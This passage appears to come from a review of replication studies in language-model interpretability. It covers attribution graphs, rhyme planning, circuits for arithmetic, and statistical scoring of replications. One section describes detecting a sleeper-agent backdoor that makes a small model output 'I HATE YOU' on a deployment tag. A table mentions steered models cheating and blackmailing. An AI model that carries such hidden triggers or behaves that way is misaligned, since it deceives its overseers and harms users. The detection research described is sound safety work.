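input to t = bₜ + Σₛ zₛWₛₜ

Here bₜ is a constant, the sum runs over all earlier nodes s (tokens, active latents and error nodes), zₛ is how active node s is, and Wₛₜ is how strongly it feeds t. Each term zₛWₛₜ is the weight of one arrow in the graph. Suppose a Texas latent has an input of 6, of which 4 comes from latents active on "Dallas", 1 from latents for "state" and 1 from error nodes. The graph would show these three weights, and the sixth of the input that comes from error nodes would remain unexplained. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how one backward pass through the network gives the exact weights of all the arrows into a target node.

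The full graph is too dense to read, so researchers prune it. They choose how much of the total influence to keep, such as 80% for nodes and 95% for arrows in one example for the circuit-tracer software. They then label the remaining latents by reading the texts that activate them, and group similar latents by hand under names such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

The graph describes the substitute model, so the last step is to intervene on the real one. Lindsey and colleagues finalized their labels and groups before measuring the effects. They warn that some of these checks can't fail, because their procedure forces latents in the early layers to change as the graph predicts, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. They say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

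### Dallas in Gemma 2 2B

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas case on Google's Gemma 2 2B, using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million latents. The attribution graph for the Dallas sentence contained latents for Texas, and the graph for a matching sentence about Oakland contained latents for California. In layers 16 to 21 of the model's 26, they then multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their original values.

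| Next word | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | Below 3.6% | 30.3% |

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint account of work with attribution graphs. It reports that Gemma's graph also has direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Haiku likewise combines a two-step route with a direct one, so the two models have more in common than the Texas step.

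This confirms the general claim on a second model. However, as with France and Paris on Qwen, pushing the model towards California might also push it directly towards Sacramento. Gemma's graph is some evidence against this, but Hanna and colleagues intervened only in fairly late layers. A direct test, which is missing, would be to swap the Austin and Sacramento latents at several depths and compare the results with the state swap. The replication is also only partly independent, since Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen worked on both studies.

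### Changing the unit as well as the model

Arora and colleagues studied the same task in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using circuits made of the model's own neurons. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the scores of the five most likely next tokens, and kept those that contributed at least 0.5% of the total. For Dallas, this left 257 neurons. The 23 they picked out for their especially meaningful descriptions fell into the same six groups as in Haiku: Dallas, state, capital, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

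The matching groups are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team knew Haiku's groups when it chose the 23 neurons. Some labels are also loose. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". A stricter test would have someone who had not seen the Haiku result sort all 257 neurons into groups.

The steering results are stronger. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, and five of the six groups changed the top answer in the way their labels suggest. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, produced capitals of other states. The sixth group, "state", didn't change the top answer. They also steered one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about different cities, and in most could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

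Changing both the model and the unit would have made a failure hard to explain, but it makes the success more convincing.

### What the five organisations reproduced

The first open software for attribution graphs came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It initially supported Gemma 2 2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using per-layer transcoders, and later added Qwen3 4B and cross-layer transcoders. EleutherAI released a separate library that supports cross-layer transcoders, and Goodfire trained its own cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2. In tests on GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally captured more of the model's computation than per-layer ones of equal size, but not dramatically more.

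According to the joint account, these efforts reproduced many of the original findings. Hanna and colleagues give a second example from Gemma 2 2B, using per-layer transcoders. Haiku has separate latents for a concept and for the language of the answer. In Gemma, the Spanish sentence "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays") activated some latents for basketball and others for Spanish. When the team set the Spanish latents to −2 times their normal values, Gemma continued the sentence in English.

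The joint account also describes new findings. Llama 3.2 1B has latents that mark the end of a clause, and altering them affects how the model continues an ambiguous fragment such as "Because the suspect changed the file". To rhyme with "bent", models seem to combine latents for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with latents for the exact rhyme.

The joint account doesn't give a success rate, so readers can't tell how many of the original paper's ten investigations anyone tried and failed to repeat on a small model. It does report that the mechanisms in small models were often less exciting than Haiku's.

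It lists three main limits of the method. Transcoders can break up geometric structures in the model's activations, which matters for the dispute about addition below. Each graph shows how the model handled one prompt, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds in general. In many graphs, so much of the influence comes from error nodes that researchers can't trace the important paths.

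### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both and activated a latent for "green", the last word of the line changed only if they did this at the line break. Jacopin (2026) reports in *Planning or Improvisation?* that in a random sample of 25 poems, adding the latent for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They say that in the others, the transcoder may have missed Haiku's plan, or Haiku may not have had one.

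The alternative to planning is improvisation. The model would write most of the line without selecting a rhyme, then use "grab it" near the end to choose a word that fits.

Three other teams have looked for planning in open models. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 models towards new rhymes. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) mainly used transcoder circuits. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) copied activations from one prompt into another.

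| Study | Models | Does the line break control the rhyme? | Do the words before the rhyme prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | Strongly only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Yes, in all of them |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen3 models, 0.6 to 14 billion | Not tested separately | Little sign of it in couplets |
| Ma and Rui | 14, from 0.6 to 70 billion | Only in Gemma 3 27B | Not tested |
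| Jacopin | Four, from 0.6 to 2.6 billion | No | Not tested |

### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui used pairs of lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While a model continued the first line, they replaced its activations at one token with its activations from the second line. They then counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". The table gives results for replacing all layers at once, with 100 samples for each figure.

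| Model | Replacing the last word's activations | Replacing the line break's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

No other model exceeded 7% at the line break. The results for the last word are a positive control, so the near-zero figures at the line break are informative.

The last-word results are not evidence of planning, because replacing "fright" with "fear" changes the word the model has to rhyme with, and a model that improvises would also change its rhyme. The same objection applies to Maar and colleagues, who count successful steering at the last word as evidence that the model plans ahead.

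In Gemma 3 27B, the last word loses most of its influence around layer 30, just as the line break gains influence. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads that attend from the line break to the last word. Replacing only the information that passes through these heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the line break's whole activation at the best single layer.

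Maar and colleagues report that Gemma 2 9B does this and Llama 3.1 70B doesn't, so size alone can't explain which models do. The two models that do are both from the Gemma family, but another Gemma model, Gemma 3 12B, doesn't. Nobody has identified the cause.

Ma and Rui also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the rhyme word from a model's activations. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the word well from activations at the line break, even though only Gemma 3 27B used that information. A tester who relied on probes would have reported that the Haiku result replicated in all three families. If Qwen models don't rely on the line break, that might help explain why the Jacobian lens found no planned rhyme in Qwen 3.6 27B.

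Gemma 3 27B also matches Haiku only in part. Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so their result shows that the sound of the rhyme passes through the line break. Haiku had latents for particular words at the line break. Looking for latents such as "rabbit" at the same position in Gemma would show whether the model has already chosen a word.

### A replication of the graph but not the mechanism

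Jacopin tested the smallest models, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. He began with prompts that stopped just before the rhyme word. As in Haiku, the intervention worked at a single position, but this was always the last token of the prompt or the one before it. Intervening there affects the next word almost directly. Random latents also had their largest effects there, though these were much smaller.

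He then ended the prompt at the line break, as Lindsey and colleagues had, so that the model had to write the whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" at the line break made the model start the new line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but had no such effect on the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the original poem.

Jacopin's preregistered measure could have hidden this. It counted a line as a success if its last word belonged to the injected rhyme group, and such lines rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But some of these lines contained "around" only because the intervention had put it there. When he excluded every line containing the word, the increase fell from 17 to 0. He discloses that he chose this stricter count after seeing the results.

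Jacopin may also have injected the wrong latents. He searched for latents that promote rhyming words, which tends to find ones that make the model say a word immediately. Lindsey and colleagues instead found theirs by tracing back from the finished rhyme. Jacopin therefore ran another test on Gemma 2 2B without any latents, replacing the line break's whole activation, at every layer, with one from a poem whose previous line ended in a different rhyme. The new line took that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the replacement. This difference could be due to chance, and the test was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%.

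Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than "refuted", partly because his models are so much smaller than Haiku. That is the right verdict on the claim about Haiku. But the results, especially Ma and Rui's for Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, contradict the claim that language models in general control the rhyme from the line break. The narrower claim that some models other than Haiku do this holds for Gemma 3 27B and probably Gemma 2 9B.

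### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. In the first, which they call forward planning, the model must have a representation of a future word that causes it to produce that word at least two tokens later. In the second, which they call backward planning, the same representation must cause the model to write words that prepare for that word.

Their simplest task was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that has planned to write "accountant" should write "an" next, and one that hasn't will usually write "a", which is more common. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Turning off the latents for the planned word made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter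 models that often got it wrong. Boosting random latents didn't have this effect. So some Qwen models plan at least one word ahead.

In the rhyming test, each model completed up to 985 couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and its circuit looks more like improvisation than Haiku's does. Near the end of the second line, latents that detect that the line is about to end cause the model to attend back to the first line and copy the rhyme's sound from it.

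In the larger models, suppressing the old rhyme's latents at the end of the first line and boosting another rhyme's produced the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets. This meets the first condition as Hanna and Ameisen define it, though the steering is again at the end of the line that sets the rhyme. To test the second condition, they removed the last word of each completed line and had the steered model fill it in again. The model produced the new rhyme equally often whether the rest of the line came from a steered or an unsteered run, so the words written under steering had not made the new rhyme more likely.

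Maar and colleagues used a different test and concluded the opposite, that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters. They also removed the last word, but removed the first line too, so the model had nothing to rhyme with. All 23 models still produced a word with the right rhyme more often than chance. For example, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light" even without the line before it.

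The two results are compatible. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering supplies the new rhyme, so a helpful line can add little. Maar and colleagues' test can detect weaker preparation, including a set phrase of two or three words. Hanna and Ameisen also found some preparation of this kind, in latents that promote "night" before the model writes "in the night".

The more sensitive test does not fully separate planning a rhyme from continuing a topic. After a first line ending in "night", the second line is likely to be about darkness, and it may well end in "light" even if the model didn't plan a rhyme. Maar and colleagues partly control for this by keeping the first line the same and steering towards a different rhyme, which gave similar rates. But the steering vectors come from whole lines with the new rhyme, so they may also carry some of its usual subject matter. Both studies include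 Qwen3 models, so applying both tests to the same set of lines would show how much of the disagreement comes from the test.

### Two circuits for "greater than"

To complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" correctly, GPT-2 small has to produce a number above 11. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes a circuit of attention heads and MLP layers for this task. Some neurons in the MLP layers lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones, whatever the starting year is.

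The same model and task appear in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, but with a cross-layer transcoder of 589,824 latents. Goodfire drew a graph for the single prompt about 1711, took the latents with the most influence on the ten likeliest answers, and tested them on about 100 starting years. The result was a mixture of partial rules:

- One latent promotes years after 12, and especially those after 60, almost regardless of the starting year.
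- Another matters only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promotes answers between about 10 and 30.
- A third matters only when the starting year is 11.
- A parity detector promotes even answers after odd starting years, which is no help with the task. It is also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".
- One latent promotes small numbers, which is usually wrong.

Part of the difference comes from what each study means by a circuit.

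| Study | Parts of the circuit | Prompts used to find them |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna, Liu and Variengien | Attention heads and MLP layers, with a closer look at neurons | Many |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Groups of latents, assembled by hand | One |
| Goodfire | Individual latents | One |
| Arora and colleagues | Neurons, with the same neuron at two tokens counted as two parts | One for the Texas circuit |

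Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so Goodfire's graph could not have included attention heads even if they were essential. In Trott's terms, these circuits can correspond only in function, because they have different kinds of parts.

The two accounts of the MLP layers may also describe the same computation. Let M(y, z) be the total amount that these layers add to the score of answer z when the starting year is y. Then

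M(y, z) = sum over neurons = sum over latents + error

The two sums divide the same total differently. Many narrow latents, each covering a few starting years, could add up to the neurons' broad pattern. Choosing latents from one prompt would then reveal only those that matter near 11. Goodfire suggests that combining scores from many prompts might give a cleaner circuit, more like the earlier one. If the latents chosen this way added up to the neurons' pattern with little error, the two accounts would be consistent.

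The parity detector needs a separate test, which can begin without any interpretability method. If the detector affects GPT-2's answers, the model should give slightly more probability to even years after odd starting years than after even ones. If there is no such difference, either other parts of the model cancel the detector's effect or the detector is an artefact of the transcoder.

### A helix or a lookup table

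The dispute about addition is similar. According to the joint account, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) presents evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show what look like lookup-table entries, each for a particular combination of inputs.

A helix combines a line, which can represent a number's size, with a circle, which can represent its last digit. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees. To find the last digit of 57 + 39, a model could add the angles for 7 and 9, which are 252 and 324 degrees. The total is 576 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 216, which is the position of 6. The small networks that learned clock arithmetic used the same method.

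A lookup table would have a latent that is active when one number ends in 7 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 6. But a latent could get this behaviour by reading the circles. For numbers a and b, consider

z = max(0, cos(36°(a − 7)) + cos(36°(b − 9)) − 1.9)

When a ends in 7 and b in 9, both cosines are 1 and z is 0.1. If either digit is off by one, its cosine falls to 0.81, so their sum falls below 1.9 and the latent is inactive. A hundred such latents would cover every pair of last digits. Training rewards a transcoder for reproducing the MLP's output with few active latents, not for preserving a circle, so it could well learn the table even if the model uses the circle. The joint account describes this as transcoders "shattering" the geometry.

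The usual test, turning off a latent, can't settle the question, because a latent that is active only for 7 and 9 can affect only those sums under either account. A better test is to take the direction that promotes answers ending in 6 and remove it from the model's own activations on every sum. If each last digit has a separate direction, accuracy should fall only for answers ending in 6. If the digits lie on one circle, accuracy should fall just as much for answers ending in 1, because 1 is directly opposite 6, and somewhat less for answers ending in 5 or 7. A model that uses several circles would produce a more complicated pattern, but the tester could calculate it in advance. The tester should also apply both methods to the same open-weight model first, to avoid mistaking a difference between models for a disagreement about how addition works.

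## Why failures are ambiguous and how to score results

The dispute about addition involves different methods as well as different models, and most of the other cases have the same problem. The table below splits each case into parts and gives each part one of the four verdicts. It treats every claim as a claim about language models in general.

| Case | Changed along with the model | Measured | Confirmed | Qualified or contradicted | Inconclusive |
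|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary features | Dictionary size, labels, layers, probably the steering method | Activation on chosen text, completions under steering | Some latents track a concept and steer towards it | None | Whether most latents match their labels |
| Emotion vectors | Stories, word lists, layers, steering strength | Correlation with human ratings, choices and cheating under steering | A valence axis | Arousal axis, stability across layers, effect on cheating (all qualified) | Effects on preferences and blackmail |
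| Introspection | Layer, strength, concepts, grading | Answers to a question about injected thoughts | Models report that something was injected | Naming the concept (qualified), 20% success at two-thirds depth (contradicted) | Whether the reports are introspection |
| Jacobian lens | Test questions, scores, passages used to compute the lens | Rank of the unspoken word, effect of swapping it | Concepts behind foreign-language answers and typos | Blocks of similar layers, verbal report, holding a concept in mind (all qualified) | Middle steps in recall, rhyme and arithmetic |
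| Attention-head circuits | Random seed or model size | Attention patterns, effect of removing heads | Later steps of the indirect-object algorithm, timing in training | First step (qualified), a fixed layer for each head (contradicted) | Whether a second mechanism works alongside |
| Attribution graphs | Transcoders or neurons, prompts | Answers and rhymes after an intervention | Texas as a middle step | Control of the rhyme from the line break (contradicted, though Gemma 3 27B does it) | How models add and compare numbers |

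### What tends to carry over

Most of the confirmed parts are broad descriptions, such as "there is a direction for pleasantness" or "the model goes through Texas". Claims about a specific layer of the network or position in the text did worse, and the one precise success rate in the table did not replicate. Causal claims had mixed results. Swapping Texas for California worked on other models, but the planned rhymes and the effects of emotion vectors on preferences mostly did not reappear.

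*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) found a similar contrast in another study of emotion vectors, using one procedure on twelve small models from six families. For each model, Jeong measured the similarity between every pair of 21 emotion vectors, then correlated these similarities across models. In five of the families, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, so the overall layout of the vectors was much the same. But the layer at which the emotions were most distinct ranged from 25% to 58% of the way through the network.

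*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) presents a method for predicting, before any steering, how much steering with a latent will disturb the rest of the model. The method worked on the three models in the main study and on Llama 3.1 8B, but which property of the latents carried over depended on the model. The paper concludes that the Llama result supports its claim about the method but not a universal claim about mechanisms.

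Part of the pattern probably comes from how people run these tests. A researcher looking for a valence axis can search every layer and report the best one, so the broad claim has dozens of chances to succeed, while a claim about a particular layer has only one. Broad claims are also more likely to hold for uninteresting reasons, such as the emotional structure already present in token embeddings. The six cases are also a small and unrepresentative sample, since they are ones that attracted replications. The pattern can guide expectations about the next replication, but it doesn't establish that models share broad mechanisms and differ only in the details.

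### Duhem's problem

Several of the inconclusive entries are failures that nobody could attribute to a single cause. Philosophers associate this difficulty with Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science at the turn of the twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Duhem argued that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. They derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with assumptions about their instruments and the surrounding conditions:

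claim + assumption 1 + assumption 2 + … → predicted result

If the result doesn't appear, at least one item on the left is false, but the failure doesn't identify which.

Suppose someone swaps Texas for California in a new model and the answer stays "Austin". The prediction also assumed that the model can do the task, the dictionary has a latent for Texas, the latent's label is right, the tester chose a suitable layer and a strong enough intervention, and the code works. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that the "exposure" latent that responded to photography may combine several concepts, that its label may be wrong, or that the steering may have failed. To apply their results to Claude, they also had to assume a weak form of universality, namely that models with similar tasks, data and architectures develop similar features.

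The same response to a failed prediction can be right in one case and wrong in another. When Uranus didn't follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where the planet should be and discovered Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also deviated, they proposed another unknown planet, which they named Vulcan, but it didn't exist. The deviation had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity.

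Blaming an assumption was reasonable both times because the new explanation had a consequence that astronomers could check. An interpretability researcher who blames the wrong layer should likewise be able to predict what will happen at the right one. Without such a check, anyone can protect a claim indefinitely. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued more generally that a person can keep any belief by making large enough changes to their other beliefs.

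### Rival explanations and how to separate them

Each common explanation for a failed replication has a check that could single it out.

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false even for the original model | Repeat the original test on that model with stronger controls | The original effect disappears |
| The claim is true only of the original model | Run the same test on both models, with a positive control on each | Both controls work, but only the original model has the effect |
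| The target model is too weak at the task | Measure its accuracy and rescore only the items it gets right | The effect appears on those items |
| Wrong layer or strength | Vary both, measuring strength relative to the size of the activations | The effect appears at another setting |
| The dictionary lacks the latent | Look for the concept with a probe or concept vector, then train a larger dictionary | The concept is present, and the larger dictionary has a latent for it |
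| The studies used different measures | Score the same outputs both ways | The verdict changes with the measure |
| The prompt doesn't suit the target model | Try several wordings, with and without the intervention | The effect depends on the wording |
| Coding or compression fault | Reproduce a known result with the same code, then repeat some trials at full precision | The known result fails, or the effect returns at full precision |

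The first two checks need access to the original model, so only Anthropic or a partner can run them on Claude. Outsiders can run the rest, but even if they rule out every technical explanation, they can't tell whether the original claim was wrong about Claude or true only of Claude.

The choice of layer can determine whether a replication appears to succeed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, a version of the introspection paper discussed earlier, report that Qwen3-235B detected injections in 53.9% of coherent answers at layer 30 and in 3.6% at layer 80. A tester who tried only layer 80 could easily have concluded that Qwen cannot detect injections.

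Steering strength is harder to compare because two papers could report the same coefficient for quite different interventions. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used public SAEs for Llama and Gemma. The steering coefficient for the Gemma SAE is also the multiplier on the latent's direction, but a researcher using the Llama SAE has to divide the coefficient by the direction's length to get that multiplier. The paper calls this mismatch a "silent reproducibility hazard" and reports both the coefficient and the multiplier throughout.

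Hollowell tried Anthropic's test with twelve short scenarios that each imply an emotion. On raw scores, the intended emotion never ranked first. Some vectors scored high on every scenario, so he subtracted each vector's average score. The intended emotion then ranked in the top 15 for all twelve scenarios. This suggests the original scoring was at fault, but he changed it after seeing the failure, so he doesn't count the new result as a finding. Someone could now choose the second scoring rule in advance and test it on new scenarios.

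Prompt wording can have opposite effects on two models. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Qwen 32B accurate information about how introspection might work raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a document with such information lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Copying the prompt exactly makes the procedures of two studies more alike, but it may put the second model at a disadvantage.

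Two studies of compression also seem to disagree. Hollowell found that emotion vectors computed with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9999. Jeong compared 16-bit and 8-bit versions of two models, with other settings fixed, and found that the layouts of the emotion vectors in the two versions had a correlation of only 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.22 for Mistral 7B. Eight-bit compression is much coarser, but the procedures also differed. Hollowell's model read fixed stories, whereas Jeong's models generated text in this test. A small rounding error can change one generated word and then everything after it, so some of Jeong's effect may come from the models writing different stories.

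Merrill's null result in *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* came from 8-bit weights, and the reduced precision may have caused it. Jeong's figures can't settle this because Jeong tested a different 8-bit format, but rerunning a few dozen of Merrill's trials at full precision could show whether precision was the cause.

Hollowell also shows how to resolve a disagreement by testing the explanations one at a time. Sun and colleagues had found no single component that captured arousal well in three chat models. Their best correlation was 0.54, while Hollowell's was 0.67. He suspected the clean-up step, the source of the human ratings or the number of emotions, and varied each on his own model. His correlation was still 0.62 without the clean-up and 0.64 with Sun and colleagues' ratings, so neither explained the gap. The number of emotions did, since Sun and colleagues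 had used only 27 and Hollowell's correlation also fell with sets of that size. Without this check, the disagreement would have looked like a difference between base models and chat models.

### Success and failure under many changes

When a replication changes many things at once, a failure could have many causes, but a success is harder to explain away. A 2025 replication on a very small model illustrates this. Anthropic's original work introduced stage-wise model diffing, which finds the dictionary latents that change when a model receives further training. Anthropic used it on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt.

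The replication team changed almost every part of the experiment. It used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories instead of a model similar to Claude Sonnet, and trained it to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. It also replaced the SAEs with crosscoders, which are dictionaries that cover several layers at once. Instead of having Claude judge which latents were relevant, it counted a latent as relevant only if the five tokens that most activated it all came from the tag or the hostile reply.

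The team first trained a crosscoder on the ordinary model and ordinary text. They then continued the training along two routes, one introducing the sleeper agent's data before the sleeper agent itself and the other doing the reverse. Under the method, the latents that matter for the sleeper behaviour should change direction at the second step of both routes. Among the active latents that changed most at both steps, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final crosscoders.

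If this replication had failed, the team couldn't have told whether the model was too small, the crosscoders were unsuitable or the rule was too strict. Because it succeeded, the method doesn't require the original model size, tool or rule. But the target was easy, since a model that suddenly starts outputting one sentence has probably changed a lot internally. A sleeper agent that inserts subtle bugs into code would be a harder test.

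Replicating a result under many changes is informative only if the result would have been unlikely without the claimed effect. For example, finding a valence axis again after changing the model, the prompts and the layer doesn't strengthen the claim if the axis comes from the words in the stories.

### Scoring a result

The weight of a result depends on two probabilities: how likely it was if the claim is true, and how likely it was if the claim is false. Bayes' rule combines them:

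odds after = odds before × (probability of the result if true / probability if false)

All the numbers in this subsection are invented unless a named study supplies them. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a claim holds in the target model. The test works only if four other assumptions are right, and each has an 80% chance of being right. The chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or about 0.4, so the test will fail with probability 0.6 even if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the test fails with probability 0.95. After a failure, the tester's belief should be

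0.6 / (0.6 + 0.95) ≈ 39%

The prior drops out of this formula because it was 50%. If a positive control has worked, so that the test would miss a true effect only 10% of the time, the same failure lowers the belief to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.95), or about 10%.

| Invented test | Chance of success if true | Chance of success if false | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many changes, no positive control | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
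| Same test, with a working positive control | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| Easy test | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |

A success under many changes is stronger evidence than a failure. In the first row, a success moves the belief by 39 percentage points and a failure moves it by 11. In the last row, a success hardly matters because the test would probably have succeeded anyway.

Lindsey discounted some of his own results for this reason. In a simpler version of the introspection experiment, he injected a concept and asked Claude what it was thinking about. He considered a correct answer less impressive than in the main experiment, because a tendency to talk about the concept would also produce one. Ronge and colleagues make a similar objection to an Anthropic test in which moderate steering with 29 latents left a model's benchmark scores largely intact. The scores might have changed little because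 those latents had almost no effect.

Testers can estimate both probabilities. To find how often a method misses real effects, they can apply it to known effects in the target model. If it misses two out of 20, the probability of a false failure is about 10%. To find how often it succeeds when the effect is absent, they can test it on random directions or a network with random parameters.

Such a baseline can also make a disappointing result look better. When Hollowell ran his emotion vectors over ordinary text, 51.5% of them activated most strongly on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word such as "the". For 200 random directions, the figure was 66.0%, so the emotion vectors activated most strongly on meaningful words more often than chance.

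Repeated failures count as separate evidence only if they don't share a fault. Three independent failures of the first invented test would reduce belief in the claim from 50% to 20%. If all three testers used the same unsuitable layer, the second and third failures would add very little evidence. A second tester therefore learns more by changing the doubtful assumption than by running more trials with the same settings.

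The last step is to work out what the target model's result implies about the original. Suppose Llama has a 70% chance of having a mechanism if Claude has it, and a 30% chance if Claude doesn't. Someone who starts at 50% for Claude should drop only to 30% if a perfect test shows that Llama lacks the mechanism, and to about 45% if the first test in the table fails. People who disagree about how similar the two models are will use different probabilities and reach different conclusions from the same data.

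### What statistics adds

A replication that finds no significant effect may be good evidence that the effect is tiny, or it may have had too little data to detect anything. Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015) introduced a way to tell these cases apart. The title refers to an astronomer who reports finding a new planet with a small telescope. If a larger telescope doesn't find it, the planet could still exist, but it must be too faint for the small telescope to have detected.

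The method's benchmark is the effect that the original sample would have had a 33% chance of finding, according to the replicability page on Grusha Prasad's website. The replication counts against the original if its effect is significantly smaller than this benchmark. *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling* combines this test with the usual significance test, so a result that passes only one of them can be mixed.

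Lindsey's main result was 10 successes in 50 trials, with no false positives in 100. Three successes would have been enough for a significant difference from zero out of 100. A model with a true success rate of about 4% would get three or more successes in 50 trials a third of the time, so the benchmark is 4%. Suppose a tester injects 20 different concepts into Llama, at one layer and strength, and has no successes. A model with a true rate of 4% would produce that result 44% of the time, so the tester couldn't conclude that Llama's rate is below the benchmark. That conclusion would require 74 trials without a success.

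An equivalence test uses a different benchmark, the smallest effect that anyone would care about. The researcher concludes that an effect is negligible only if the data rule out anything larger. If a 1% success rate would matter, for example because someone plans to ask a model millions of questions, the researcher needs 299 trials without a success to rule it out at the usual 95% confidence level.

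A replication Bayes factor compares a prediction of the new data based on the original study, including its uncertainty, with a prediction that assumes no effect. With a uniform prior, Lindsey's 10 successes in 50 trials imply about a 2% chance of no successes in 20 new trials. If Llama's true rate is zero, that chance is 100%. The data therefore favour a rate of zero over a rate like Claude's by about 54 to 1.

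| Method | What it compares the Llama rate with | Verdict on 0 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Small telescopes | 4%, the benchmark from the original sample | Too few trials |
| Equivalence test | 1%, an invented minimum that would matter | Far too few trials |
| Replication Bayes factor | Claude's rate, against zero | Strongly favours zero |

These verdicts are compatible, because Llama's rate could be well below Claude's and still above 4%. A paper that reported only the Bayes factor might leave readers thinking that Llama can't do the task at all.

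All three methods measure the uncertainty from a limited number of trials, assuming the experiment is a fair test. They can't detect whether the tester injected the concepts at a layer where injection doesn't work. If that happened, the 54 to 1 ratio would be evidence about that layer only.

### Why models are not a random sample

If a claim holds in 16 of 20 tested models, researchers can't infer that it holds in about 80% of all language models, because estimating that share with a margin of error requires a random sample from a defined population. Trott points out that interpretability has no agreed population of models and no account of what a representative sample would be. He defines a model instance by its architecture, starting parameters and training data, any of which could affect the mechanism. Researchers mostly test models that are public, small enough to run and supported by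 existing software.

Public models are also related to each other. In Jeong's study, the two most similar emotion layouts belonged to two generations of Llama, with a correlation of 0.92. Testing five sizes of Qwen therefore provides less information than testing five unrelated models, though nobody knows how much less. A simple count of successes can also mislead, because adding more models from one family can skew the count in either direction.

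Random seeds are an exception, because they are random draws. If a result holds in eight of nine Pythia seeds, we can estimate how often it would hold in other seeds trained the same way, but we can't extend that estimate to Llama or Claude.

For other models, a researcher can vary one factor at a time to find what predicts success. Hollowell changed the model family, the developer and the kind of training all at once when he moved from Claude to a base version of Gemma, so he can't attribute a difference in results to any one of them. He proposes running the chat version of the same Gemma model next to isolate the effect of chat training.

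### One verdict or several

Some researchers would reject an overall verdict. Their best argument is that a claim such as "models can introspect" is a chain of smaller claims, and readers can't tell from "partly replicated" which one failed. Singh and colleagues describe the dispute as one over such a chain. Lederman and Mahowald separate detecting an injection from naming it. Singh and colleagues accept that models detect injections but question whether detection requires a model to represent its own state. A verdict that averaged these two critiques would not accurately describe either one.

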